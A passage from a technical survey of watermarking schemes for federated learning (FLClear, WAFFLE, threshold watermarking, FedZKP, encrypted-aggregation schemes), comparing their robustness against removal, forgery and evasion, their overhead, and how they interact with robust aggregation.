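|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 2 and 7 | 1, 1 | Match |
| Client B | 4 and 7 | 1, 1 | Match |
| Outsider D | 3 and 7 | 0, 1 | No match |
| Outsider E | 2 and 4 | 1, 1 | False match |

E never joined, but A set one of E's two positions and B set the other. Three of the ten positions are 1, so an outsider with two random positions has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of a false match.

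A and B share position 7 without any trouble. In FedIPR, two clients may need opposite signs from the same weights, whereas nobody in a Bloom filter ever needs a 0. New names can't block old ones. They only fill the array with 1s, which makes false matches more common. For $K$ names, $m$ positions and $h$ hash functions, the chance of a false match is about

$$\epsilon=\left(1-e^{-hK/m}\right)^{h}$$

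With the best choice of $h$, achieving a chance of 0.1% requires ten hash functions and 14.4 positions per client, while one in a million requires twenty hash functions and 28.8 positions.

A Bloom filter alone does not fit more clients into the same number of bits, because ten separate bits per client already give a 0.1% chance of a full match by luck. A federation could still benefit from using one. If the clients merge their names into one array before training, they all write the same string, and averaging reinforces it.

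Gu and colleagues class FedMark as a white-box scheme. Of the ten earlier schemes they compare, only FedMark both resists forgery and avoids conflicts without added restrictions, but it needs the clients to collaborate. A common array would explain that requirement, because somebody has to merge the names.

In any scheme built this way, clients must fix their names before training, for instance in a published digest like the one in Merkle-Sign. Otherwise an outsider can try names until one matches, which takes about a thousand attempts at a false-match rate of 0.1%. The scheme must also allow for tampering, because a real member is guaranteed to match only if the array is intact. If tampering flips 1% of the bits, a client with ten positions fails the check about one time in ten. Accepting nine positions out of ten would let most of these clients pass, but in a half-filled array it makes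 false matches eleven times as likely.

### FLClear: a secret vector that produces a picture

In FLClear (November 2025), each client's mark is a small picture that a person can recognise, such as a logo, and its key is a short list of numbers. The client recovers the picture by running the classifier backwards on those numbers.

Gu and colleagues do this with a transposed model, which runs the classifier's weights in reverse. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by the weights and adds an offset, while the transposed layer subtracts the offset and multiplies by the transpose of the weights. For example, a layer with weights (2, 1) and offset 0.5 turns two pixels (0.3, 0.4) into the score 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5. The transposed layer turns that score into (1.5 − 0.5) × (2, 1) = (2, 1), which is not the original pair. The reverse pass is therefore a second function of the same weights, and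 training can shape it while the forward pass keeps classifying.

A classifier with ten classes produces ten scores, so the client's secret vector $v$ has ten numbers. The picture must have the size of the training images. During local training, the client adds random noise to $v$ to make many variants. Variants close to $v$ should produce the picture, and variants further away should not. With $T$ for the transposed model, $wm$ for the picture, $v^+$ and $v^-$ for near and far variants, $a$ for a weight between 0 and 1 and $\mu$ for a margin, the penalty is

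$$L_c=a\,\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(T(v^+),wm)\big)+(1-a)\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{SSIM}(T(v^-),wm)-\mu\big)$$

SSIM, the structural similarity index, is 1 for identical images and falls as their structures differ more. Gu and colleagues print the last two quantities in the opposite order, which would reward far variants for resembling the picture, contrary to the aim they describe. The client adds this penalty to its ordinary loss and uploads the classifier as usual. It does not upload the vector or a set of normalisation statistics, the averages and variances that the transposed model needs to work.

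Gu and colleagues tested federations of 10 to 50 clients on four image datasets. As the number of clients grew, SSIM stayed above 0.9 on most datasets, although on CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.91 to 0.88. Changing how strongly training favoured the picture hardly affected accuracy, but the weakest setting gave an SSIM of 0.38 on MNIST, compared with 0.98 at the recommended setting. The pictures also take more training rounds to converge than the main task.

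The clients' watermarks should not conflict, because random vectors rarely resemble each other and each client's picture therefore gets its own region of the input space. Gu and colleagues show that the similarities between vectors are low for 20 clients. But each vector has only ten numbers, so some similar pairs are likely with more clients. Fifty clients form 1,225 pairs, and roughly ten of these would have a cosine similarity above 0.7 by chance (1 means the same direction). The clients also share one set of weights, which has to produce every client's picture. To measure capacity, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures with patterns of random dots and recovered up to 3,072 bits per image, with error rates between 0.65% and 2.44%. This is far more than FedIPR's few hundred bits per client, but it does not show how many clients beyond 50 one network can serve.

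### Does a recognisable picture remove the threshold?

Gu and colleagues present verification by eye as a way to avoid arbitrary statistical thresholds. A judge who sees a hospital's logo emerge from the model needs no explanation of error rates. But their procedure also includes a numerical test, which accepts a claim when SSIM reaches a threshold $\tau$, and they use this test to measure forgery.

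In the experiments, the forger has the global model and knows how FLClear works. Without changing the model, he searches for a vector that makes it output a chosen picture. In the case that is harder to defend against, he also knows the client's real picture. The table gives his success rate over 300 attempts, with and then without the penalty on far variants. The last row gives the similarity of a genuine mark after the model is compressed to 4-bit weights.

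| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries accepted at $\tau=0.3$ | 25.0% / 99.7% | 9.3% / 100% | 0.7% / 100% | 0.3% / 100% |
| at $\tau=0.5$ | 22.0% / 68.0% | 0% / 37.3% | 0% / 48.3% | 0% / 65.7% |
| at $\tau=0.7$ | 16.3% / 67.0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 36.0% | 0% / 0.7% |
| at $\tau=0.9$ | 0% / 55.3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 21.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Genuine mark after compression | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

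The penalty helps, but so does the choice of threshold. On MNIST, forgeries still pass at 0.7, so the threshold has to be near 0.9. That threshold would reject a genuine mark in a compressed Fashion-MNIST model, where the right threshold is just above 0.5. Forgeries aimed at a random picture instead never reached 0.3.

A person looking at the picture also applies a threshold, though not a numerical one, when deciding how blurred a logo may be. This decision is harder when a thief has trained his own picture into the model, because both pictures then appear, with the thief's more blurred. Gu and colleagues recommend an appropriate threshold for this case too. The tests also don't show false-match probabilities nearly as small as those of a long bit string, since no successes in 300 attempts only rules out success rates above about 1%.

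It may also be unrealistic to limit the forger to adjusting the vector. In a dispute, each claimant presents both a vector and normalisation statistics, so a forger could tune the statistics too, and a large network has thousands of them.

With FLClear, each client can prove its claim independently because it can produce its picture without help, but verification is not simple. The verifier needs the weights, a correctly rebuilt transposed model and the client's statistics, and then has to judge the result.

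### The same secret positions for every client

A group that only wants to recognise its own model doesn't need separate marks. In *PPFL-RDSN*, He and Joshi (2025) train a network that restores compressed images, and they want clients to notice if the server sends back a substituted model. All clients hold the same secret key for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The function selects each weight to carry the mark with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01, and assigns it a sign $w_j$ of plus or minus 1.

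During training, every client pushes the chosen weights $\theta_j$ slightly in the chosen directions, towards a small target $\beta$. To verify, a client averages over the set $J$ of chosen positions:

$$S=\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\theta_j w_j$$

An unmarked model should give a score near 0 and a marked one a score near $\beta$, so the client accepts anything above $\beta/2$.

With this arrangement, averaging makes the pattern easier to detect. Suppose each client pushes a weight by 0.01, while its ordinary training moves that weight by about 0.1 at random. The noise hides the push in any single client's update. Averaging 100 clients leaves the push at 0.01 but reduces the noise to about 0.01, provided the noise is independent across clients. The pattern is then easy to detect over thousands of positions.

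He and Joshi state that 500 positions keep the chance of a false match below one in a million. They derive this from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. But for values between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, the correct exponent is a quarter of the one they use, so the same guarantee takes four times as many positions.

Their experiments with ten clients provide little evidence about the mark itself. The robustness table compares image quality after pruning and further training, but has no scores for the mark. Marked models score up to 0.21 decibels worse than unmarked ones, though He and Joshi put the maximum at 0.08. The privacy noise they also add may cause all of this loss, because the figures before any tampering are identical to those they give for the private model in another test.

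The weak point is that every client has the same key. He and Joshi argue that even large groups of attackers could not find the positions, which is plausible for attackers without the key. But a single member can compute the list and set those weights, at most about one in a hundred, to zero. Removing 70% of the weights in the same experiments caused a loss of only about 0.6 decibels, so this would barely degrade the thief's copy. A member could also pass the key to the server, which could then write a valid mark into a substituted model. He and Joshi exclude such behaviour by assuming that clients may be curious but follow the rules, which is too generous an assumption for protection against leaks by members.

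### Splitting the key

*Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, ICML 2026) keeps the single mark but gives no client the key. At least $t$ of the $K$ clients must cooperate to verify the mark.

They use Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number in a polynomial. If $t=2$ clients are needed to recover the secret, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the line is $5+3x$, where the secret is 5, the line's height at $x=0$. Client 1 receives the height at $x=1$, which is 8, client 2 receives 11 and client 3 receives 14. A line through a single point can have any height at $x=0$, so one client alone learns nothing about the secret. Two points determine the line, so clients 1 and 2 can together recover the secret as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. For larger $t$, the polynomial has degree $t-1$. The watermark key is a long vector $\tau$ of random numbers. A trusted dealer shares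 each entry among the clients in this way and then deletes the key.

Clients can embed the watermark without anyone rebuilding $\tau$. Each client multiplies its share by a public coefficient. For three clients, the coefficients 3, −3 and 1 turn the shares 8, 11 and 14 into 24, −33 and 14, which add up to 5. According to the project page for *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (2026), every client adds its own piece, suitably scaled, to its model before uploading it. The uploads go through secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only their sum to the server, so the server gets a model shifted in the direction of $\tau$ without receiving $\tau$.

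The coefficients depend on which clients take part. If client 3 drops out at the last moment, the remaining pieces add up to −9 instead of the key. Clients 1 and 2 could have used the coefficients 2 and −1 if they had known in advance, but fewer than $t$ clients can't produce the key at all. The method therefore suits a few hospitals better than phones that often join and leave.

For verification, each member multiplies the suspect model's weights $\theta$ by its share $s_i$, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A coalition $C$ of at least $t$ members then combines these sums, again with public coefficients $\lambda_i$:

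$$\langle\theta,\tau\rangle=\sum_{i\in C}\lambda_i\,\langle\theta,s_i\rangle$$

The result measures how closely the model aligns with the key, without revealing the key. Members convert it into a cosine similarity and compare that with the similarities between unmarked models and random keys, which had a standard deviation of 0.0089 on CIFAR-100. The test counts a model as marked if its similarity is at least four standard deviations above the mean ($z\geq4$), or about 0.036. An unmarked model reaches this threshold about three times in 100,000.

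Bakr and colleagues compared this shared mark with separate random keys for each client. With 16 or more clients, the separate marks fell below the detection threshold, because each client's key enters the average with a weight of only $1/K$. The shared mark remained detectable with 128 clients, at a quarter of the strength. The comparison is somewhat unfair to separate marks in general, because clients in the baseline push with a set strength. FedIPR's penalty, by contrast, keeps pushing until the bit is right, and FedIPR's marks survived well with 20 clients.

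With 32 clients, marking the models lowered accuracy from 88.08% to 87.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.98% to 53.67% on Tiny ImageNet, which is less than the variation between runs. The mark survived the removal of up to 90% of the weights, and further training with a fifth of the original data. Distillation, in which a thief trains a new network to imitate the stolen one's outputs, did remove the mark, but the thief needs a substantial part of the training data to get a good copy.

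The split doesn't protect the key completely. Clients receive the global model every round and can watch it drift in the direction of $\tau$. Bakr and colleagues simulated a member who estimates the key from these intermediate models and trains against it. This weakened the mark faster than ordinary training did, but by the time the mark was undetectable, the model had lost much of its accuracy. They didn't prove that a better estimate is impossible. Verification can also leak the key if the coalition announces exact results. Raising one weight of the suspect model by 1 changes $\langle\theta,\tau\rangle$ by the matching entry of the key, so a member who can request many tests could recover the key entry by entry. The coalition should announce only a yes or no and limit the number of requests.

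A client loses the ability to prove anything alone. If ten hospitals set $t=7$, any four can block the other six from verifying, out of malice or because they have lost their shares. With $t=3$ that danger is small, but three dishonest members can rebuild the key and strip the mark. At any $t$ above 1, a hospital in a dispute with its partners is worse off than it would be under FedIPR. The scheme also assumes everyone follows the protocol during training. Secure aggregation hides the individual uploads, so nobody would see which client had left out its piece.

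### Proof by one client under a shared mark

*FedZKP* (2023) restores some of that independence by separating the watermark from the credential. Before training, each client generates a secret vector and a matching public input. The server combines the public inputs, hashes them and sends the hash to every client as the watermark. Each client starts embedding the hash only after checking that it is correct and covers the client's own input.

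A client can later claim the model by giving a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that the client knows a secret without revealing the secret. The client can do this alone and as often as necessary. Under FedIPR, by contrast, a client that reveals its key and message in a public dispute also shows everyone how to erase its mark.

However, the secret vector protects only the ownership claim. All the clients know the hash and help embed it, so a disloyal client is much better placed than an outsider to remove the mark. The credential is also created before training, so a client that registered and then contributed nothing would hold one as valid as everyone else's.

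## Efficiency in WAFFLE: the server embeds one mark

In FedIPR, FLClear and the threshold scheme, the clients embed the watermark, so they do most of the extra work. WAFFLE, the 2020 scheme by Tekgul and colleagues, leaves all of this work to the server. Clients train exactly as they would without a watermark, which suits a federation of phones. The model has a single owner, and the same trigger set marks every copy.

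### Marking before, after or during training

An owner who marks the model only after training leaves every earlier copy unmarked, including the nearly finished one from the previous round. Adi and colleagues also found that further training or pruning removes a mark more easily if it was added to a finished model.

If the owner instead marks the model before the first round, every copy starts out marked, but the mark then fades because clients train on ordinary data, which doesn't reinforce the trigger answers. Tekgul and colleagues tested this with 100 triggers and ten possible labels. After 100 to 250 rounds, the model still gave the intended answer to an average of 27% of the triggers on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10. An unmarked model gets 15 or more right about 7% of the time, so the CIFAR-10 mark was practically gone. A score of 27 is much harder to explain by luck, but it is far below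 the 47 that the owner needs under their rule, which they set so that an unmarked model would pass with a probability below $2^{-64}$.

In WAFFLE, the server therefore renews the mark in every round:

1. Before the first round, it trains the initial model on the trigger set until the model answers every trigger as intended.
2. It sends the model to the chosen clients, which train it on their own data, and averages the results.
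3. It tests the average on the triggers. If fewer than 98% of the answers are right, it trains the model on the triggers alone, one pass after another, until the score reaches 98% or it has made 100 passes.
4. It sends out the resulting model for the next round.

Each retraining step is ordinary gradient descent on a batch $T_b$ of triggers:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\ell(w;T_b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The server has no real data to train on while embedding the mark, so large steps could harm the model's performance on its main task. Tekgul and colleagues set $\eta$ to a twentieth of the clients' step size.

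Suppose the model classifies 91 of the 100 triggers correctly after averaging. One pass might raise this to 95 and another to 98, where the server stops. If the model still scores 98 after the next average, the server runs no passes in that round. The model learns most of the watermark before the first round, and later passes only repair the damage from averaging.

In WAFFLE, the server retrains the model after the updates have been combined, so it needs to read their average but not the individual updates. This makes WAFFLE compatible with secure aggregation and, in principle, with any robust aggregation rule.

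### Triggers made without any client data

Many trigger sets for image classifiers are made by altering training photographs, which the server in WAFFLE doesn't have. Merkle-Sign deals with this by having each client train an auto-encoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images), which adds to the clients' work. According to Lansari and colleagues, the server then averages these networks and generates triggers from the result. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* mentions that the server could instead synthesise inputs resembling the clients' data, but the methods for this take a lot of computation.

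To make WAFFLE's triggers, called WafflePattern, the server only needs to know the size of the input images and the number of classes. It fills images with random noise and adds a coloured shape to each. Each class has one shape, with its own colour, orientation and position, and every image with that shape gets the same label. For ten classes, the set has ten images per class.

The repeated shapes make the set easy to learn, because the network can learn ten shapes instead of memorising each image, as it must with pure noise. On CIFAR-10, the initial training took 30 passes with WafflePattern and 200 with pure noise.

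### Conditions and measurements

Tekgul and colleagues require that the mark be verifiable at any round, that it survive any removal attempt that doesn't ruin the model, and that it need no training data. For performance, they add that accuracy should stay close to that of an unmarked model, and that marking should add no rounds or data traffic and little computation for anyone.

The WAFFLE experiments used 100 clients, ten of them per round. A five-layer network was trained on MNIST and the much larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Each client held 600 digits or 500 photographs, divided equally among the classes. The four training settings ranged from one local pass per round for 250 rounds to 20 passes per round for 100 rounds.

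At the end of training, trigger accuracy was about 99%. The marked models were at most 0.17 percentage points less accurate than unmarked ones on MNIST and at most 0.63 points on CIFAR-10. The server made about 3% as many retraining passes as the clients made local passes. Its share of the computation was even smaller, because a retraining pass covers 100 triggers and a client's pass covers 500 or 600 images.

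Training with WafflePattern took about as many rounds as training without a mark. Pure noise needed even less retraining on MNIST (0.9%), but the model then took about twice as many rounds to reach 99% accuracy. The extra work for the clients would have far exceeded the work the server saved.

In a harder test, each client held examples of only two classes. Trigger accuracy stayed at 99% or above and test accuracy changed little. The models needed more rounds to learn the task, with or without a mark.

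### Four separate costs

A single overhead figure does not show which party bears the overhead. Battery use on a phone matters more than a second of computation on a server, and the owner may never have to run verification.

In the CIFAR-10 setting, training runs for 250 rounds, and in each round ten clients make one local pass over 500 images each. The clients make 2,500 local passes in total and process 2,500 × 500 = 1.25 million images. If the server's retraining comes to 3% of those passes, it makes 75 passes over 100 triggers, or 7,500 images. The initial 30 passes add 3,000 images, which brings the server's total to 10,500, or 0.84% of the number the clients process.

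Suppose instead that each client has its own 100 triggers and trains on them in every local pass, as FedIPR's trigger loss requires in some form. Every pass grows from 500 images to 600, or 20% more work per client. Over the whole training this adds 250,000 images, about 24 times the server's total in WAFFLE. If a client adds an equally large batch of triggers to every batch of photographs, its work doubles.

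| Cost | WAFFLE | Every client adds 100 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Client computation, per local pass | 500 images, as without a mark | 600 images |
| Server computation for marking, in total | 10,500 images | None |
| Communication | Same message size, about as many rounds | Same message size; more rounds if the marks slow learning |
| Verification | 100 queries | 100 queries for each client's mark |

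FedIPR's other loss term, which writes a message into the scale parameters, takes much less computation. With 50 bits and AlexNet's 896 scales, computing the sums takes 50 × 896 = 44,800 multiplications per training step. This is negligible compared with processing even one photograph, since AlexNet has over two million convolution weights and uses each one many times per image. Lansari and colleagues therefore expect weak devices to be limited by computation for triggers and by capacity for messages in the weights.

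In WAFFLE, clients have to wait for the server to finish retraining before the next round can begin, a delay that image counts don't show. Marking by clients avoids this wait because they do it in parallel during their own training. The cap of 100 passes limits the delay in WAFFLE.

For phones, an extra round can easily take longer than the marking itself. VGG16 has about 138 million weights, or 550 MB at four bytes each. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second, so each upload takes about nine minutes.

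Verification takes 100 queries no matter how many clients there are. If 1,000 clients had separate trigger sets, checking a suspect model against all of them would take 100,000 queries, which a thief is more likely to notice.

### How well the mark resists removal

Tekgul and colleagues count a watermark as removed if trigger accuracy drops below 47% while test accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. When a single client trained the final model for 100 more passes on its own data, trigger accuracy stayed at 88% or more on MNIST and 93% or more on CIFAR-10.

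The other attacks were pruning and Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patterns that push any image into one class and then trains the model to ignore them. The attackers pooled their data, and the table gives the smallest share of clients that succeeded.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 50% | 50% |
| Pruning, then further training | 40% | 40% |
| Neural Cleanse | 40% | 10% |

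The weakest result depends heavily on the five-point limit. With Neural Cleanse, a single client acting alone could reduce trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 25% and 35% if it was willing to accept a drop in test accuracy from about 86% to about 75%.

A thief can also leave the mark in place and refuse to answer suspicious queries. In one test, a client trained a detector on its own CIFAR-10 photographs and a set of unrelated images. The detector caught 64% of the triggers and wrongly flagged only 0.8% of ordinary queries. That left 36 triggers with a marked answer, fewer than the 47 the owner needs.

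When clients held only two classes each, a lone thief's detector flagged at least 53% of ordinary queries, which would make the stolen service useless. Tekgul and colleagues conclude that evasion is not a concern in practice, since real clients' data are uneven. This seems too optimistic, because two classes out of ten is an extreme case and a thief could add public photographs to his own.

### A later check on the copies sent out during training

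In her diploma thesis at TU Wien, *Black-box Model Watermarking in Federated Learning*, Sakhnovych (2024) retested WAFFLE alongside other black-box schemes. She used the same two datasets and similar networks, with 20 clients that all trained in every round, and ran each configuration three times.

The main concern is the copies that clients receive before training ends. An intermediate copy is valuable if its accuracy is within five points of the final model's, and unprotected if its trigger accuracy is below 47%. With WafflePattern triggers, WAFFLE left no copy both valuable and unprotected. With triggers of pure noise, it failed on MNIST. The small network learned the digits within a few rounds, but the server reached its limit of 100 passes before it had restored the mark. In two of the three runs, the server sent out two or three valuable, unprotected copies each, and the third run failed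 to train.

Client marking did worse on this test. When one client out of 20 added WafflePattern triggers to its data, between 23 and 28 of the 50 intermediate copies on CIFAR-10 were valuable and unprotected. Multiplying that client's update by ten solved the problem on CIFAR-10 but still left three or four such copies on MNIST.

The table below compares the extra work, measured in batches of up to 50 images, when both sides use WafflePattern triggers and the marking client's update has normal weight.

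| Task and data | Rounds | Server, extra batches | One client, extra batches | Client's final trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly mixed | 50 | 123 | 100 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 1,000 | 129 | 2,000 | 100% |
| MNIST, evenly mixed | 50 | 125 | 100 | 76% |
| MNIST, two classes per client | 500 | 240 | 1,000 | 94% |

The client adds two batches in every round, even when the mark is already stable, while the server stops once the mark is stable. Running twenty times as many rounds on CIFAR-10 added almost nothing to the server's work. These results support WAFFLE's claim of low overhead. But Sakhnovych found that pure noise added much more overhead than WafflePattern, contrary to the 2020 figures, and suspects that the two studies measured overhead differently.

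She also found a weakness in marking the model so thoroughly before the first round. At that point the model has learned nothing new except the triggers, so the change in its weights is a nearly pure record of the mark. A thief who knows the starting weights $\theta_0$ and receives the first marked copy $\theta_1$ can subtract the difference from the final model $\theta$:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

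The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the attack. With $\alpha=1$ and evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data, trigger accuracy for WafflePattern fell from 98% to 39%, while test accuracy fell only from 87.1% to 86.7%. The attack also worked in most other settings. But the thief needs $\theta_0$, which is easy to get if the server starts from a public model, as many owners would.

Sakhnovych proposes raising the required trigger accuracy as the model's accuracy on the clients' data rises. The server would require only 49% trigger accuracy when the model gets 37.5% of the clients' data right, and the full 98% once it gets 75% right. No client then receives a copy that has learned only the triggers. This change raised the server's work from 123 batches to 149 on evenly mixed CIFAR-10, but from 240 to 1,423 on MNIST with two classes per client. It also makes clients test each new model and report the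 result, so the marking now affects them too.

It left another attack about as effective as before. In that attack, the thief reconstructs typical inputs for each class from two different copies and trains the final model to give those inputs other labels.

### From a hundred clients to millions of phones

WAFFLE looks well suited to very large federations because its trigger set doesn't grow with the number of clients. But both studies simulated their clients on a few powerful computers, and neither measured battery use on phones or the effect of lost connections. Lansari and colleagues note that devices in such federations are often unreachable.

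Each client also takes part less often when there are many more clients. With ten of 100 clients per round, a client takes part about 25 times in 250 rounds. If the server draws 1,000 of ten million phones per round, it reaches at most 250,000 phones in 250 rounds, and most never take part. The model may need many more rounds to learn from such varied data. The 1,000-round result on CIFAR-10 is encouraging, but the same 20 clients took part in every round.

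The removal thresholds also don't carry over to larger federations as percentages. Ten per cent of the clients in the CIFAR-10 test is ten people with 5,000 photographs between them, but ten per cent of ten million phones is a million people. Tekgul and colleagues reasonably argue that so many strangers won't pool their private data. They also say that the attack depends on the amount and variety of data, not on the number of accounts, so a company that already owns a few thousand suitable photographs might need only one phone in the federation.

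### What a trusted server and a single mark leave out

WAFFLE doesn't work when clients encrypt their updates so that the server can't read the average. It also leaves the owner's evidence with the server's operator, who has the triggers and could sell an unmarked copy. Clients can't check whether the model contains the mark.

Tekgul and colleagues suggest that the server could give each client a different part of the trigger set if the clients own the model jointly. The set would then have to grow in proportion to the number of owners, which might reduce the model's accuracy. They leave this to future work.

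A single shared mark also cannot show which client leaked the model. FedTracker keeps WAFFLE's triggers and adds a separate mark for each client, but the resources the server needs then depend on the number of clients. Xu and colleagues' scheme also gives each client its own mark, and its server needed 6.85 seconds per round for ten clients. That time grows in proportion to the number of clients, so 1,000 would take more than 11 minutes per round. *FedOT* needs about 335 MB of server storage per client, or 335 GB for 1,000. *EmbTracker* avoids training separately for each client by training one mark and copying it to a different trigger for each.

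## Secrecy for client backdoors: encryption and defensive aggregation

In some federations, clients don't trust the server with readable updates, because an inversion attack can reconstruct training examples from them. If the clients encrypt their updates to prevent this, WAFFLE no longer works, but a client can still embed the watermark. *Secured federated learning model verification* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2021) proposed a scheme for this case, and *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) extended it. Both schemes use a backdoor as the watermark and depend on the encryption to keep it secret.

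### Adding numbers without reading them

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. In a toy version, clients encrypt a number by raising 2 to that power, so 3 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 16. The server multiplies 8 by 16 and gets 128, which is $2^7$. A client then decrypts this to 7, the sum of 3 and 4. Anyone could decrypt numbers in this toy version, but real schemes use secret keys and randomness, so even two encryptions of the same number look unrelated.

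In a federation, the clients hold the decryption key. They encrypt their updates, the server averages them in encrypted form, and the clients decrypt the new model. Yang and colleagues use CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate decimal numbers, in a federation of 100 clients with plain federated averaging.

The encryption slows training and increases data traffic. *Improving Efficiency in Federated Learning with Optimized Homomorphic Encryption* (2025, by a different Yang) describes significant delays for large models such as the language model BERT. Compared with full encryption, *DictPFL* (2025) reduces data traffic by a factor of 402 to 748 and speeds up training by a factor of 28 to 65. Training then takes less than twice as long as without encryption. These savings come partly from leaving many parameters out of the encrypted updates, so a client's mark would have to fit into the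 parameters that remain.

### Why the server can't simply retrain the model

To retrain an encrypted model on triggers, the server would have to do every calculation on encrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption supports addition and multiplication, which are enough to compute polynomials, but neural networks also use other functions. For example, many layers replace negative numbers with zero, which depends on the sign of each number, and encryption hides the signs. The server could approximate these functions with polynomials, but that would take a lot of computation, and the server still couldn't read the trigger accuracy to decide when to stop.

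White-box marks have the same problem because the penalty of Uchida and colleagues contains a sigmoid and FedIPR's contains a maximum. *A White-Box Watermarking Modulation for Encrypted DNN in Homomorphic Federated Learning* (2024) identifies these non-polynomial functions as the main reason traditional watermarking fails under encryption.

The server can still add a fixed pattern of small numbers to the encrypted weights, but it can't check whether the mark was embedded successfully or how much accuracy it cost. The 2024 paper adapts the embedding to encrypted models and gets results equivalent to those on unencrypted models. *FedCrypt* (2024) trains a function that reads the mark from the encrypted model's internal values on a trigger set. Both marks are white-box. *FedHoeffCrypt* (2026) applies server-side marking to encrypted federated training of intrusion detectors for connected devices.

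### A tenfold update from one client

In Liu and colleagues' scheme, only the client that started the federation embeds a watermark. According to Lansari and colleagues, this client generates images of random noise, assigns them a label and trains its copy of the model until it has memorised them. The scheme assumes that the server is untrustworthy and that other clients may be malicious. A fully trusted third party settles ownership disputes.

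The server may choose this client only rarely, and its mark fades in between. To compensate, the client multiplies its update by

$$\lambda=\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of clients in the federation and $n$ the number chosen per round. With $N=100$ and $n=10$, the factor is 10. Suppose that all clients hold equal amounts of data and that writing the mark moves some weight by 0.02:

| Marking client | Change it sends | Effect on the global model in that round | Average effect per round |
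|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part in every round, unscaled | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Takes part in one round in ten, unscaled | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Takes part in one round in ten, scaled | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

On average, scaling exactly makes up for the missed rounds. Lansari and colleagues write that the client multiplies its weights by $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ has to multiply the change in the weights. If nine clients returned a weight unchanged and the tenth returned ten times its value, the average would be 1.9 times the old weight, which would ruin the model.

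The match with full participation is only approximate, because one large step can overshoot where ten small steps would have adjusted along the way, and because the other clients train without the triggers in about nine rounds out of ten. Scaling also amplifies the client's ordinary learning, which biases the model towards that client's data.

The method doesn't extend to many owners either. If all ten chosen clients scaled their updates, the model would move ten times as far as intended in every round, and training would probably fail. It also doesn't suit phones. With ten million clients and 1,000 chosen per round, $\lambda$ is 10,000, so even after averaging, the update would enter the model at ten times its original strength.

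Encryption hides the scaling from the server because an encrypted 0.2 looks no different from an encrypted 0.02. The other clients, however, decrypt the global model and can measure how far it moves each round. If all the original updates are equally long, the scaled one moves the model between 1.9 and 3.3 times as far as usual, depending on how well the updates agree in direction. A client that notices these jumps doesn't know who caused them, but the server knows who took part in each round. If the client and server share this information, a few jumps could be enough to identify the marking client.

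### Keys against forged claims

Triggers made of noise are easy to forge. If they all have the same label, the model may learn to give that label to any noise image. A thief could then make new noise images that pass the watermark test.

Yang and colleagues instead build the triggers from noise patterns and a secret key based on a permutation (an ordering of elements). In a simplified version, each trigger consists of patches of noise, and the key determines their order. The number of possible orders grows from 24 with four patches to about $10^{17}$ with 19. In a dispute, the owner reveals the key, and the arbitrator rebuilds the triggers and checks the model's outputs on them.

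A thief could search for the owner's key or choose a new one and hope the model gives the right answers. Yang and colleagues estimate that a search would take 3,170 years. That figure corresponds to about $10^{10}$ attempts, but their formula gives roughly $10^{17}$ keys, so a full search at the same speed would take ten million times as long. A thief can also test as many new keys as he likes on the stolen model, so the acceptance threshold has to allow for many attempts. Registering the owner's key before the model leaks would also help.

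Yang and colleagues' published verification procedure checks only the labels, so the key offers no protection unless the arbitrator also checks that it produces the submitted images.

Without this check, a thief could submit any images that happen to produce the right answers. In FedIPR, Li and colleagues tested forged triggers made with a separate model, and the marked CIFAR-10 model gave the intended answers to only 9% to 11% of them, about the rate expected by chance. A thief who made the images with the stolen model itself would probably do much better. Training 200 forged triggers into the model worked after 80 passes but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

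### What a server without encryption can filter out

A server that can read the updates can detect one ten times as long as the others just by comparing their lengths. It can also use robust aggregation, which many papers call defensive aggregation.

Trimmed mean works on each weight separately. The server sorts the clients' values, drops the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Suppose four clients change a weight by −0.02, 0.00, 0.01 and 0.03, and the marking client sends 0.20. The plain average is 0.044. After the server drops −0.02 and 0.20, the average is 0.013, and the mark is gone from this weight. If the client had sent an unscaled 0.02, its value would have been neither the highest nor the lowest and would have stayed in the average.

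Krum judges whole updates. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious and gives each update $u_i$ the score

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in \mathcal{N}_i}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the round. With ten clients and $f=2$, each score is a sum over six neighbours. If normal updates have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the squared distance between two of them is 2, which gives a score of 12. An update of length 10 is at a squared distance of 101 from each of the others, so its score is 606. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, and Bulyan adds a trimming step to a selection of this kind. Filters for language-model updates can be stricter still.

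Lansari and colleagues expect Krum to easily detect the scaling in both schemes. They note that neither team tested its scheme with defensive aggregation.

Li and colleagues did test FedIPR, whose clients write bits into normalisation scales and also train on triggers, without multiplying their updates by $N/n$. Ten clients trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with 80 bits or 80 triggers each:

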